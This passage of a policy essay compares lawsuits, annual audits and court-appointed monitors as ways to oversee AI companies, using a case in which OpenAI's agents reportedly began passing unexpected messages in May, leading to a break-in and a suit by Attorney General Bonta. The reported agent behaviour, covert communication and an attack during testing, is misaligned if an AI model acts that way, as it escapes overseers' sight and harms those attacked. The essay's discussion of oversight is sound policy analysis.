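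A lawsuit comes late, as Bonta's case shows. OpenAI's agents began passing unexpected messages in May, the attack peaked in mid-July, and Bonta sued 18 weeks later. A court may then take years. Santa Clara County filed the lead-paint case in 2000, and the manufacturers settled in 2019.

An annual audit could have come too late as well. Preventing the break-in would have required someone who was there in May or June and could make OpenAI stop the test. Illinois doesn't give its auditors that power, and Anthropic has not announced that METR has it.

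Lawsuits and audits work better together. Bonta's deception claim depends on what OpenAI chose to say about its safeguards, so a company that promised less would be harder to sue on that claim. A law that requires a published framework removes that incentive to say less. Audit reports and retained logs would also give a court evidence recorded before the harm, when nobody yet had a stake in a lawsuit.

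A successful lawsuit can also lead to compulsory oversight. American courts and settlements sometimes impose an outside monitor on a company that has broken the law, and a judge who ordered OpenAI to change its testing would need a way to check that it had complied. If the judge appointed a monitor, OpenAI couldn't dismiss it, while its competitors could still choose their own overseers.
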